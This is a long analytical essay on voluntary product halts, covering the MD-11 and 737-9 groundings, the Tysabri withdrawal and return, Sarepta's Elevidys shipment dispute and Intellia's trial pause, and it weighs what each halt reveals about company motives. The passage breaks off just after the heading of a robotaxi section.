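The FAA explained its decision to end the MD-11 grounding less fully than its decision on the 737-9. Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reported that the agency said it had approved Boeing's protocol "after extensive review" and referred further questions to Boeing and the airlines. Outsiders could still compare the repair with the NTSB's account of the failure and see that the repair addressed the part that broke.

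Two weeks before the MD-11 returned to service, Morgan McGarvey, the congressman for Louisville, wrote to the FAA asking it to ground the aircraft permanently (McGarvey, 2026). He wrote that accidents had destroyed at least ten MD-11s since 1990, and cited the aircraft's instability on landing as well as the stress around its pylons. The FAA's exit criteria covered the fault suspected in the Louisville crash, but a new bearing doesn't change how the aircraft lands, so an observer who doubted the whole design could reasonably find the criteria too narrow. In late November 2026 a FedEx MD-11 ran off the end of a runway at Miami. The NTSB is investigating, and the accident is not yet evidence for either side.

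UPS never tried to meet the criteria. It retired its entire MD-11 fleet by the end of 2025 and recorded an after-tax loss of $137 million on the aircraft. McGarvey's letter attributed the retirement to safety concerns, but UPS (2026) described it to investors as speeding up its fleet modernisation. The write-off probably overstates what UPS gave up for safety, because it was a non-cash charge and the airline was already replacing old aircraft.

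Western Global, the third operator, relied on the MD-11 more than the other two, since the type made up most of its 19 aircraft. It warned staff of "highly invasive" inspections, then began furloughing pilots on 22 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *MD-11 Grounding After Crash May Linger on ‘Invasive’ Checks* (2025). Air Data News reported that the airline later resumed flying MD-11s.

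By December 2026 FedEx was using 24 of its 28 MD-11s, which were 33 years old on average, according to *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) counts 29 MD-11s and reports that FedEx had ordered 16 new Boeing freighters and planned to retire the MD-11 by 2032.

### How little of each grounding was voluntary

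| | 737-9 | MD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| From accident to voluntary halt | Hours, at Alaska | Three days, at UPS and FedEx |
| From voluntary halt to FAA order | Less than a day | The next day |
| Condition before the order | Alaska's own maintenance and safety inspections | Further engineering analysis by Boeing |
| Condition after the order | An inspection written by Boeing and approved by the FAA | Inspection and bearing replacement, written by Boeing and approved by the FAA |
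| Flying that continued | Alaska's 166 other 737s, plus flights by its sister airline | About 91% of the UPS fleet and 96% of the FedEx fleet |
| From voluntary halt to first commercial flight | 21 days | 184 days, at FedEx |

In both cases the airlines' own conditions lasted less than a day. The FAA had strong but incomplete control over the conditions that replaced them, since both directives allowed Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority to approve alternative repairs that met the aircraft's certification standards.

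The airlines could reasonably keep flying their other aircraft, because the suspect parts belonged to particular models and they had grounded all of those. Flying the other aircraft also limited the disruption. Alaska cancelled 110 to 150 flights a day but moved some passengers onto aircraft of its sister airline, Horizon. UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11s just before their busiest season, and aviation experts warned that a long grounding could delay holiday deliveries (Michigan Public, 2025). The ban also hurt FedEx's results in the spring quarter, according to *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026).

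### What can an airline prove in the hours before an order?

A sceptic would give the airlines almost no credit. If they knew an order was coming, they gave up only the flights they would have made before it arrived. For Alaska, that was less than one day of a 21-day grounding, and for FedEx, about one day of 184. An airline that cared only about its reputation would gladly give up so few flights to say it had acted first.

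How much flying an airline expects to lose by grounding its jets early depends on how sure it is that the regulator will order a grounding. Let *q* be the chance that an order comes one day later, and *T* the number of days the airline would stay grounded if no order came. Stopping early loses one extra day of flying in the first case and *T* days in the second, so the expected loss is *q* + (1 − *q*)*T* days. If *T* is 20, an airline that is 95% sure of an order expects to lose about two days. An airline that is only 50% sure expects to lose more than ten, so its grounding is a much more serious commitment.

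Alaska's decision looks better on this measure than the sceptic allows. Alaska grounded its 737-9 fleet less than four hours after its first public statement about the accident, before the FAA had announced anything. An FAA order was likely but not certain, and United, facing the same prospect, kept some of its jets flying. But the accident happened on an Alaska flight, so Alaska had more reason than United to worry about both its reputation and the safety of its next flight.

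The airline also controlled *T*. Minicucci expected to finish within days, and the first aircraft were back in service by the next afternoon. If *T* is three days, even an airline that puts the chance of an order at no more than half expects to lose only two days of flying. The quick return of the 18 aircraft is therefore better evidence about Alaska than the grounding. It shows what the airline considered enough to resume flying when the decision was still its own, and the FAA later required more.

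The sceptic's case against UPS and FedEx is stronger. After Boeing advised them to stop flying the MD-11, an airline that continued would have had to justify its decision if a second one crashed, and the FAA would have had to justify allowing the flights. Even a careless operator would probably have complied, so outsiders can learn little from the halt about how careful either airline is.

The two airlines kept flying the MD-11 for three days after an engine tore off one, until Boeing gave its advice. That delay is less telling than it might seem, because there was a case for waiting. Only one similar aircraft had crashed after losing an engine, decades earlier, and investigators had blamed improper maintenance, according to Funk. Until someone examined the wreckage, the fault could have been confined to a single aircraft. Boeing and the FAA were better placed to judge the design, and neither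 acted sooner.

So the claim about what a grounding reveals of a company's motives holds for UPS and FedEx, and partly for Alaska, but it would be wrong if applied to safety. A grounded aircraft cannot lose an engine in flight, whatever its owner's reasons for grounding it. Broderick noted in *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues* that the grounding gave investigators time to work without the risk of a similar accident.

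Commitments that no order requires are better evidence of motive. Alaska promised two things that the FAA's directive did not require: to inspect the door plugs of each new 737-9 on delivery, and to send more of its own staff to check work on Boeing's production line. Both would continue to cost the airline money after public attention faded, although outsiders had only the airline's word that it followed through.

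## Tysabri, 2005–2006: a drug withdrawn, re-examined and returned with restrictions

The drug makers Biogen Idec and Elan suspended Tysabri on 28 February 2005. They could not fix the drug the way FedEx got its MD-11s flying again, by fitting a new bearing, because the action that made the drug work probably also made it dangerous. If they ever sold it again, the hazard would remain, and they could only measure it, tell patients about it and limit who faced it.

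Tysabri (natalizumab) treats multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which white blood cells enter the brain and spinal cord and damage the coating of nerve fibres. Most patients have relapses, attacks in which they may have trouble seeing or walking. Tysabri is an antibody that patients receive by drip every four weeks. It attaches to white blood cells and makes it harder for them to leave the bloodstream.

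In one of two large trials, patients on Tysabri averaged 0.25 relapses a year, compared with 0.74 on a placebo. This 66% reduction was about twice what the standard drugs had achieved. Both trials were meant to run for two years, and the FDA had required two years of evidence for earlier multiple sclerosis drugs. For Tysabri it accepted about one year of results, according to the FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System (PCNS) Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2006). On 23 November 2004 it granted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness on early evidence while it finishes its trials. About 7,000 patients received up to three doses each before sales stopped.

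### Two infections in the trials

White blood cells must reach the brain to fight infections there. Almost all adults carry the JC virus, which is normally dormant. In people with weak immune systems, it can invade the brain and cause progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), which is usually fatal and had no known treatment at the time.

At about noon on 18 February 2005, Biogen's senior officers learned that two trial patients had developed PML, according to Chief Judge Lynch (2008) in the investor lawsuit *New Jersey Carpenters Pension & Annuity Funds v. Biogen Idec Inc*. Both patients had taken Tysabri for more than two years together with Avonex, an older Biogen drug for MS. One, a 46-year-old woman, died that month after 37 infusions. The other, a man of the same age, survived with severe disabilities after 28 infusions.

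Doctors had at first mistaken the woman's symptoms for worsening MS, and she received another infusion in January. The man's brain scan had shown an unusual lesion in October 2004, a month before the drug was approved, but nobody immediately recognised it as PML.

Biogen said it told the FDA about the cases on the day it learned of them, according to the legal blog Patent Baristas. The public learned of them ten days later. Patients had infusions every four weeks, so about a third of them would have been due for one during those ten days. The delay is partly excusable because one of the two diagnoses was still unconfirmed on 18 February.

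The companies then suspended sales and all trial dosing after discussions with the FDA. The halt to sales was voluntary, but the FDA also placed the trials on clinical hold that month, so the companies could not restart them on their own. By contrast, the maker of another drug, Elevidys, at first refused when the FDA asked it to stop shipments in 2025. Avonex stayed on the market because doctors had not typically seen PML in patients on the approved MS drugs, so there was little safety reason to withdraw it. Biogen could therefore still sell it to some of the patients who had lost access to Tysabri.

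### Finding and examining 3,000 people

From March to August 2005, Biogen tried to re-examine the people who had taken Tysabri in its main trials, in a study it designed with the FDA. Doctors at the trial sites had to document at least three attempts to reach each patient. They examined 2,046 of the 2,248 eligible MS patients, of whom 1,869 had taken Tysabri. The companies ran a similar review of patients who had taken it for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, or for rheumatoid arthritis.

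Each MS patient was asked to see a neurologist, who took a history and looked for problems that are unusual in MS but can appear early in PML, such as loss of language. Nearly all patients also had a brain scan. Before scanning began, specialists agreed on how to tell a PML lesion from an MS lesion. Central reading centres checked the local results and needed an older scan for comparison in about 35% of cases.

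Anyone with suspicious symptoms or a suspicious scan had to give spinal fluid, which two laboratories at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested for the virus's DNA. The laboratory with the more sensitive test found faint traces in seven samples but could not reproduce the result. It got the same kind of false positive from five samples in a Swedish comparison group, which made the seven easier to dismiss.

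Three outside experts judged the suspected cases: Eugene Major, an NIH specialist in the JC virus; David Clifford, a neurologist at Washington University; and Tarek Yousry, a neuroradiologist in London. Three Biogen employees also took part but could not vote or stay for closed sessions. According to NIH's *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006), the experts received 44 referrals and confirmed no further cases. Yousry and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 2 March 2006, five days before the FDA held a public hearing on the drug.

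This third-party check was far better than the one the Comet's reviewers had made, but it was not fully independent. The companies supported the examinations and scans, and Biogen decided which old trials to leave out. Major's own laboratory ran the decisive tests for the committee he chaired. But the Tysabri reviewers could overrule the company, and they published their findings, including the limits of their work.

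### A third case in an old file

The most damaging discovery concerned a 60-year-old man who had taken Tysabri for Crohn's disease and died in December 2003, apparently of a brain tumour. When Biogen re-examined the slides of his brain tissue, it found PML. Stored blood samples from two months before his symptoms began contained DNA from the virus that causes PML. Biogen announced the case on 30 March 2005.

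The finding was unwelcome for Biogen, which hoped to sell the drug again. Until then, the company could have blamed the combination with Avonex. The man had fallen ill after only eight doses of Tysabri and, according to the FDA case history, took no other immunosuppressant during the last five. However, he had stopped taking one about three months before those five doses began, so its effects could have lingered.

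This announcement is the best evidence that Biogen was really investigating. It contained damaging information that outsiders would probably not have learned otherwise, since the man's death already had an accepted explanation.

### How solid was one in a thousand?

Three cases among 3,116 examined patients gave a risk of about one in 1,000 over an average of 17.9 months of treatment. With so few cases, the estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

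The average also combined patients who had taken the drug for very different lengths of time. Among those with MS, 1,053 had received at least 24 infusions, roughly two years' worth, and 718 had received fewer than 12. Both MS cases were in the longer-treated group, a rate of about two per 1,000, and none were in the shorter-treated group. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they were a reason not to apply the average to someone planning to take the drug for years. Across all three diseases, only about 300 of the patients reviewed had received at least 36 infusions.

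Doctors also did not examine 90 MS patients who had taken Tysabri, including 22 they could not trace and 25 who declined. One missed case among the 90 would have raised the estimate to about 1.3 per 1,000.

The study also did not formally include the 7,000 people who had taken the drug outside trials. The researchers argued that doctors would probably have diagnosed any PML in this group because the disease is so severe. But doctors had at first misdiagnosed or missed all three known cases, which weakens that argument. A better reason to expect few cases is that these patients had received at most three doses.

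### A hearing in public

In February 2006, the FDA lifted the clinical hold and let Biogen resume treating MS patients who had already taken Tysabri in trials. This was the first step of a staged return, but it could provide little evidence for the next step because PML had taken more than two years to appear in the MS patients who developed it.

The FDA asked an advisory committee on 7 and 8 March whether sales should resume. It had announced the hearing in January and invited anyone to submit evidence or speak, according to the FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2006). It also published its own analysis of the trials and its questions for the committee, including whether the danger was confined to patients taking a second immunosuppressant and whether the FDA needed more data before deciding.

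Three hours of public testimony drew a standing-room-only crowd, the trade publication BioWorld reported. Nearly all the patients who spoke said Tysabri had helped them and asked to have it back. Pamela Clark, who had travelled from Salt Lake City at her own expense, said patients understood "the risks of doing nothing". But Greg Shoukimas, a doctor who had treated one of the patients who died, said her MS diagnosis had never been clearly established and called her enrolment in the trial "incomprehensible". He said the companies were incapable of running further studies properly.

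Patients who had done well on the drug had more reason to travel to testify than those who were unsure, and patients who had died of PML could not testify. The testimony was therefore poor evidence about the size of the risk. It was more useful for judging whether someone losing the ability to walk might reasonably accept a one in 1,000 chance of a usually fatal disease, a question laboratory tests could not settle.

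The committee voted unanimously to bring the drug back with compulsory registration of patients. But it supported letting some patients take Tysabri as their first MS drug by only seven votes to five, according to HealthDay's *FDA Advisers Endorse Return of Multiple Sclerosis Drug* (2006). The FDA eventually chose a narrower use, generally recommending the drug for patients who had not responded well enough to other treatments or could not tolerate them.

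The companies' safety plan also drew criticism at the hearing. HealthDay reported that the plan's initial version had been judged insufficient. An FDA reviewer suggested assigning specific vials to specific patients to make unapproved use harder. Committee members doubted that a planned 5,000-patient study would be useful without a comparison group, according to Pink Sheet's *Tysabri Cohort Study May Need Internal Control Group For Useful Results*.

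### The same drug under new rules

The FDA had aimed to decide by 29 March 2006 but did not approve renewed sales until 5 June, after Tysabri had been off the market for 15 months. The label now carried the FDA's strictest warning and an instruction to doctors not to combine Tysabri with other drugs that alter the immune system.

Every patient, prescriber, pharmacy and infusion centre had to enrol in a programme called TOUCH. Doctors were to get a brain scan before the first dose so that they could later tell new MS damage from PML. They were also to assess patients after three months, after six months, and every six months after that.

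The controls on each dose were stricter. Before every infusion, a nurse or doctor went through a checklist of symptoms with the patient. If any answer suggested a problem, the centre had to withhold the drug until the prescriber specifically approved it. According to Jones and Katz in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, if a centre failed to return the checklist, the company, with some allowances, stopped sending the drug for that patient.

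Biogen and Elan ran the programme themselves and reported to the FDA. This gave the companies some control over evidence about their own product, though the FDA received expedited reports of every new case.

According to AP, Robert Temple, a senior FDA drug official, had pointed out a more basic weakness at the time of the hearing: there was no evidence that diagnosing PML early improved survival. The checklist might therefore catch an infection promptly without saving the patient.

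### What the patient registry found

Some doctors hoped in 2006 that the risk of PML would be lower in patients who took Tysabri alone. In August 2008 the FDA announced that two patients in Europe had developed PML after taking Tysabri alone for more than a year.

Practical Neurology reported that in May 2009 Biogen's head of drug safety put the overall risk at 1.2 per 10,000, about an eighth of the original estimate. But many patients had only recently started treatment, so the average would stay low until more of them had taken the drug long enough to reach the dangerous period.

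Because TOUCH registered every patient, the FDA could compare the number of PML cases with the number of patients treated for each length of time. Hughes (2011), in *Changes in the Incidence of PML in Tysabri-treated Patients*, reported the results the agency had added to the label that April. Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012), in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, then estimated risk from length of treatment, earlier use of immunosuppressants and a blood test for antibodies to the JC virus, using data from trials, a Swedish registry and reports from ordinary use.

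| Data up to | Patients | PML cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Trial patients, treated for 17.9 months on average | About 1 |
| May 2009 | All patients since the return, by Biogen's estimate | 0.12 |
| January 2011 | Up to 24 infusions | 0.3 |
| January 2011 | 25 to 36 infusions | 1.5 |
| January 2011 | 37 to 48 infusions | 0.9 |
| February 2012 | All patients | 2.1 |
| February 2012 | 25 to 48 months of treatment, virus antibodies and earlier immunosuppressants | About 11 |
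| February 2012 | No virus antibodies | 0.09 or fewer |

In 2012, the highest-risk group faced more than 100 times the risk of patients without antibodies. The one-in-1,000 estimate that patients had debated at the hearing was far too high for some of them and far too low for others, and doctors could now use a blood test to help tell these patients apart. Researchers kept using the registry, and a 2019 analysis of its records linked longer gaps between infusions to a lower risk, according to *Long-term effects of natalizumab on MRI activity and clinical outcomes*.

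It is harder to say how many infections the programme prevented. Jones and Katz, who worked in the FDA division responsible for the drug, ended their account of TOUCH with the question "Does it really help?" Hughes listed the acceptable level of risk among the questions still unanswered in 2011, five years after the FDA let the drug return.

### The general counsel's shares

Biogen's top lawyer, Thomas Bucknum, sold 89,700 of the company's shares on the day he learned about the PML cases. According to the complaint by the SEC (2006), the US financial markets regulator, he had told his broker that morning that he wanted to sell, and the broker understood that he wanted at least $68 a share. At noon he attended the meeting about the cases. At about 1:30 pm he told the broker's associate to sell at the market price, then around $67. When the companies announced the suspension ten days later,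 the shares fell 42% to $38.65.

Bucknum resigned in March 2005. He later paid about $3 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the allegations, and accepted a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC distributed the money to investors who had bought Biogen shares on the day of his sale and still held them when the price fell (SEC, 2007).

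Investors also sued Biogen and its executives, alleging that they had hidden safety risks while the executives sold their own shares at inflated prices. Four other executives had sold about $72 million of shares in the preceding year, but all before the meeting on 18 February. A court dismissed the suit because the investors had not adequately alleged that the defendants intended to deceive, and the appeal court agreed in 2008. The case never went to trial, so the dismissal does not show that the executives had told investors everything they should have.

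Bucknum's sale is evidence that the ten-day delay was not harmless, since the delay gave an insider time to profit from news that patients and investors lacked. But the sale does little to weaken the safety review's evidence, which did not depend on his honesty. Government laboratories tested the spinal fluid, outside experts judged the cases, and the FDA examined the results before a public hearing.

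Biogen probably had a strong financial reason to investigate thoroughly, because it could not sell Tysabri again without convincing the FDA. That is a good argument for giving someone outside the company control over the return, since it gives even a company that cares only about sales a reason to look through its old files.

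## Elevidys, 2025: a company refuses, then agrees, to stop shipments

Biogen and Elan suspended Tysabri for all patients. Twenty years later Sarepta Therapeutics, a Massachusetts drug maker, tried a narrower pause, suspending its gene therapy Elevidys only for the patients who seemed most at risk. Within five weeks the FDA asked it to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused, but agreed three days later.

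Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a rare inherited disease that mainly affects boys. A faulty gene leaves their muscle cells without working dystrophin, a protein that keeps the cells intact, so their muscles waste away. Doctors give patients a single infusion of a modified virus carrying a gene for a shortened dystrophin, about a third the size of the natural protein. A Tysabri patient could skip the next infusion, but nobody can undo a dose of Elevidys, so a pause protects only people who are still waiting for it.

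The FDA had given Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who can walk. For those who can't walk, it had granted only accelerated approval, based on the presence of the new protein in their muscles.

### Why Sarepta stopped only some shipments

In the first half of 2025, two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after taking Elevidys. After the second death, in June, Sarepta stopped US shipments for patients who couldn't walk and continued them for those who could. Quartr's *Sarepta Therapeutics (SRPT) Status Update summary* shows that the company had arranged to discuss the pause with investors on 16 June, before the FDA issued a safety notice on 24 June. Yet the FDA later described the pause as a response to events that included that notice.

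The virus collects in the liver, and 30% to 40% of all patients, including some who could walk, developed raised liver enzymes, a sign of injury. On a call with analysts on 18 July, the company's research chief, Louise Rodino-Klapac, said the difference was that patients with more advanced disease could not recover from the injury as a younger patient would. She said the company had found no more specific risk factor (*Transcript : Sarepta Therapeutics, Inc*, 2025).

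That is plausible, but two deaths are little evidence for a dividing line. Sarepta had treated almost 1,000 patients. According to Quartr's summary, the share who couldn't walk was 15% at first and 30% in 2025. If the ability to walk didn't affect the risk of liver failure, the chance that both deaths would be among patients who couldn't walk was between about 2% and 9%. The pattern was therefore probably real. But even with no deaths among the 700 to 850 patients who could walk, their true risk could have been as high as about four in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

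Sarepta planned to end the pause by adding sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, to the steroids patients already took. Shipments would resume once the FDA agreed to the plan and doctors could carry it out. By mid-July the company was proposing to test the combination in a trial first, which made its conditions for resuming shipments stricter.

### July 2025, day by day

On Wednesday 16 July, Sarepta (2025) announced that it would cut about 500 jobs, 36% of its workforce, and stop funding most of its gene therapies for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, a related group of diseases. It had also agreed to the FDA's request to warn about liver failure in a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind. The company wrote that this appeared to resolve any material issues with the label for patients who could walk, and its shares rose.

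The announcement omitted a third death. A 51-year-old man had died of liver failure in a trial of SRP-9004, one of the limb-girdle therapies that Sarepta was dropping. BioCentury's *Third death from a Sarepta gene therapy* (2025) first reported the death on Thursday evening.

On Friday morning Sarepta's chief executive, Doug Ingram, told analysts that he hadn't mentioned the death on Wednesday because it was "neither material nor central to the topics at hand". By midday the shares had fallen by more than a third, according to Fierce Biotech's *Analysts demand transparency after Sarepta's roundabout disclosure of 3rd patient death*. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the same day that he was taking a hard look at whether Elevidys should stay on the market.

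Shortly after 2:30 pm the FDA asked Sarepta to voluntarily stop all shipments. The company refused, and complained that it had first heard of the request through the media. The FDA then announced the refusal, along with a clinical hold on Sarepta's limb-girdle trials. It also revoked the "platform technology" designation of the virus used in these therapies. On Saturday Sarepta wrote to families that it had no new safety information about patients who could walk, and that the choice of treatment should stay with them and their doctors.

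On the evening of Monday 21 July, Sarepta announced that it would pause all US shipments from the close of business on Tuesday. Ingram said it had become obvious that keeping a productive relationship with the FDA "required this temporary suspension". He did not claim to have changed his mind about the evidence. His reason was unusually frank, and outsiders should take it literally. They could learn from the decision how much Sarepta needed the FDA, but almost nothing about whether the company thought the drug was dangerous.

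Roche, which sells Elevidys outside the United States, also stopped supplying countries that had based their approvals on the FDA's. On Friday 25 July, a European Union medicines committee recommended against approving the therapy, even for young children who could walk. That evening, the FDA announced it was investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy who had received it.

On Monday 28 July the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk. The full pause had lasted six days.

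| From | US patients who can walk | US patients who cannot walk |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Shipments continue | Voluntary pause |
| 22 July | Voluntary pause at the FDA's request | Voluntary pause continues |
| 28 July | Shipments resume | Voluntary pause continues |
| 14 November | Still approved, with a boxed warning | No longer approved |
| August 2026 | On sale | Trial with sirolimus still enrolling |

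### Two deaths that investors had not heard about

Sarepta reported the limb-girdle patient's condition to the FDA as life-threatening on 20 June and his death on 3 July. It said it had also told doctors and the leaders of patient groups. It had not told investors or the general public.

Ingram said in his defence that companies normally report a trial death with the full results, at a medical meeting. But this patient had died of the same kind of liver failure as the two boys whose deaths had led Sarepta to restrict its main product, and all three had been treated with the same type of virus. Waiting may be reasonable for an isolated death in an abandoned programme, but this death bore on a risk that Sarepta had discussed at length in Wednesday's announcement. Sarepta had also told investors there that the label was nearly settled, and a reader deciding how much to trust that assurance would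 have wanted to know about the third death.

On the Friday call, an analyst asked about deaths in Sarepta's other gene therapy trials. Ingram said there were no others "associated with the therapy itself". Another analyst later asked him to confirm that there were no further deaths, in trials or in ordinary use, that the public didn't know about, and he said he could. Exactly a month earlier, Sarepta had reported the death of the eight-year-old boy, who lived in Brazil, to an FDA database. Ingram may have again meant only deaths associated with the therapy, or may not have known of the report, but the second question wasn't limited to such deaths, and an outsider who relied on his answer would have been misled.

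Rodino-Klapac also told analysts that she knew of no other life-threatening events. In November the FDA (2025) described a patient who survived a serious liver injury but developed a life-threatening blood clot in the veins of the bowel. The agency did not date the case, so it may have happened after the call.

The FDA's timing is also hard to interpret. It had known of the limb-girdle death for 15 days when it asked for the halt, and it acted the day after BioCentury's report. Makary presented this as swift action. The agency may have needed two weeks to analyse the case, or it may have been responding to the headlines. BioCentury's *Elevidys timeline raises questions about Sarepta’s and FDA’s decisions and disclosures* (2025) questioned the conduct of both Sarepta and the FDA.

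### What each side said the evidence showed

The FDA based its case on AAVrh74, the virus used in the gene therapies that all three patients who died of liver failure had received. The agency said the therapies appeared to have caused the deaths. It no longer thought there was enough evidence that Sarepta could use the virus in more than one drug without harming safety. The FDA also told Sarepta that it should restrict Elevidys to patients who could walk, and that the agency would keep investigating the risk to those patients.

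Sarepta replied that the man had a different disease and had received a different therapy, made by a different process and given at a different dose. The difference in dose is little reassurance, because he died after receiving a lower dose than Elevidys patients do. Rodino-Klapac put his dose at about 74 trillion virus particles per kilogram of body weight, and the Elevidys label specifies 133 trillion. The different manufacturing processes make this comparison imperfect.

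The company had a stronger case about who was at risk. The man couldn't walk either, although about half of the 35 to 40 people treated in the limb-girdle trials could. His death was a reason to worry more about the virus, but it didn't suggest that Sarepta was wrong to divide patients by whether they could walk.

The Brazilian case could have suggested that, because Brazil had approved Elevidys only for children who could walk. The boy died on 7 June. Roche said the doctor who reported the death had judged it unrelated to the gene therapy. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA launches probe into new Elevidys death*, the Brazilian regulator, Anvisa, also considered a link unlikely and thought severe flu might have killed him. Sarepta reported on 28 July that the FDA had concluded the death was unrelated to Elevidys.

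But Anvisa added that the drugs patients take to suppress their immune response to the therapy may have made the infection worse. A family choosing Elevidys must also accept those drugs, so it matters little to them whether the therapy itself or the drugs given with it caused a death. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair, who agreed that the death looked unrelated to Elevidys itself, called for more research into this risk. They also noted that the boy was a year over Brazil's age limit and suggested that doctors may have treated him during flu season because he was running out of time.

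### Six days at the FDA's request

The FDA recommended shipments to the same patients whom Sarepta had refused to cut off ten days earlier. This supports the company's reading of the evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the refusal was wise, since the FDA had not finished its review when it asked for the halt. Observers can also infer little about Sarepta's motives from the refusal, because both a company that trusted its data and one protecting its largest group of customers would have refused.

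Nobody had announced what finding would end the full pause or make it permanent. In its statement on the restart, Sarepta praised the FDA's review as swift and comprehensive but gave no figures from it. Tysabri, by contrast, returned only after doctors re-examined its trial patients and the FDA held a public hearing. But that took 15 months, and boys with Duchenne lose muscle while they wait. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025) described the events of those days as unsettling for families.

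The June pause is better evidence of caution than the July one. Elevidys brought in $282 million in the second quarter of 2025, or about $3 million a day. If 70% of that came from patients who could walk, the six-day July pause delayed roughly $13 million of sales, most of which the company could expect to recover. The June pause put perhaps $85 million a quarter at risk, had no end date and led Sarepta to withdraw its revenue forecast. But it also served Sarepta's commercial interests, because another death could have hurt the rest of the business.

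### The new label and the follow-up studies

On 14 November 2025 the FDA approved a new label that carries the boxed warning and no longer covers patients who can't walk. This turned a pause that Sarepta had begun voluntarily into a legal restriction. The company now needs a new approval to end it, though in June it had hoped that agreeing on a safety plan would be enough.

Patients who can walk must now have weekly liver tests for at least three months and stay near a suitable hospital for at least two. The label also addresses the infection risk raised by the Brazilian case, whatever caused that death. It warns that steroids can make infections more dangerous, even fatal, and advises against giving Elevidys to anyone with a recent or active infection.

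The FDA also required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year after treatment. That should be enough to measure how often serious liver injury occurs, but not to rule out rare deaths. If the therapy killed one patient in 1,000, there would be only about an 18% chance of seeing a death among 200 patients.

Sarepta is trying to resume treatment for patients who can't walk through a trial group called Cohort 8. According to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025), about 25 such patients take sirolimus for 14 days before the infusion and 12 weeks after it, while doctors count liver injuries and measure the new protein. At injury rates of 30% to 40%, eight to ten cases would be expected without sirolimus, so a large improvement should be visible. But if the risk of death were one in 100, there would be a 78% chance of no deaths in a group this small even if sirolimus did nothing.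 Sirolimus also suppresses the immune system further, which could mean fewer liver injuries but more infections.

Sarepta had expected the main data in the second half of 2026. In August it said it would finish enrolling by the end of the year and have 12-week results in the first quarter of 2027 (Sarepta, 2026). The dispute over patients who can walk is largely settled, but the main question from June 2025 is still open for those who cannot.

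Elevidys sales fell to $98 million in the second quarter of 2026, 65% less than a year earlier. Sarepta attributed the drop to the narrower label. But patients who can't walk had made up only about 30% of those treated, so losing them doesn't explain a fall of that size. Some families and doctors may have lost confidence in the therapy or the company. Elevidys is also given only once, so treatment uses up the pool of waiting patients. *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) also mentions emerging competition. Ingram retired in July 2026.

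### Intellia's pause, which its trial rules required

Three months after the Elevidys dispute, Intellia Therapeutics also stopped treating patients because of a liver injury, with much less argument. It was running two late-stage trials of nex-z, a one-time gene-editing treatment for transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart and nerves. More than 450 people had received nex-z.

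A patient treated on 30 September 2025 developed grade 4 liver enzyme elevations, the most severe level short of death on the usual scale, and raised bilirubin, a sign that the liver is failing to clear waste. Intellia received the report on 24 October. The case met the trial protocol's criteria for pausing, and on 27 October the company announced that it had stopped dosing and screening patients in both trials.

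The FDA placed both trials on clinical hold two days later. In early November the company disclosed that the patient had died. The FDA let the smaller trial resume in January 2026, with closer monitoring of patients' livers.

Intellia's pause was legally voluntary, but the company had little choice, since continuing would have broken its own protocol, which the FDA had on file. The pause is therefore little evidence of how cautious its managers felt that week. They had set their level of caution in the protocol, before they knew when a patient would fall ill or how much stopping would cost.

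### What a rule set in advance tells outsiders

If a company sets its stopping rule in advance, outsiders can calculate how strongly a halt suggests a higher risk. Suppose a company promises to stop if two or more of its first 1,000 patients die of liver failure. The chance of a halt is about 2% if the true risk is one in 5,000, and about 59% if it is one in 500. A halt therefore multiplies the odds of the higher risk by more than 30. When managers decide after the deaths, outsiders have to guess what else affected the decision, such as a falling share price or a call from the regulator.

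As long as someone outside the company can check the count, continued treatment also means that the threshold hasn't been reached. In the weeks before 17 July, the public couldn't tell from continued shipments of Elevidys whether another patient had died.

Rules work best when they depend on something that needs little interpretation, such as liver enzyme levels, which a laboratory can measure without anyone deciding what raised them. Ingram's first answer to analysts depended on whether a death was "associated with the therapy". A company that makes this judgement itself can keep its count of such deaths low.

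Such stopping rules can have too high a threshold or omit an unforeseen harm, and they need not include conditions for restarting. Companies often keep full protocols confidential during a trial, so the public may learn the threshold only after a patient has crossed it, although the regulator and ethics boards can read it earlier.

A medicine on sale usually has no stopping rule. On the July call, an analyst asked Ingram what would happen to the Elevidys label if a patient who could walk died, the event most likely to overturn the case for a partial pause. Ingram replied that it was very difficult to speculate.

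## Uber, Cruise and Waymo: robotaxi halts from 2018 to 2026

Robotaxis drive themselves, either with nobody at the wheel or with an employee who can take over. A robotaxi company owns every car it runs and can replace the software in all of them within days, whereas nobody can take back a dose of Elevidys. The company can therefore argue that it needn't stop operating while it makes repairs. Outsiders then have to judge a software change, which is harder for them to inspect than a new bearing.

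Uber halted its tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, halted its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, refused in 2025 to stop driving during school-bus hours, but took its cars off freeways in 2026. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), oversees recalls. A robotaxi recall usually consists of a software update and a public filing that describes the defect.

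### Uber returns on slower streets

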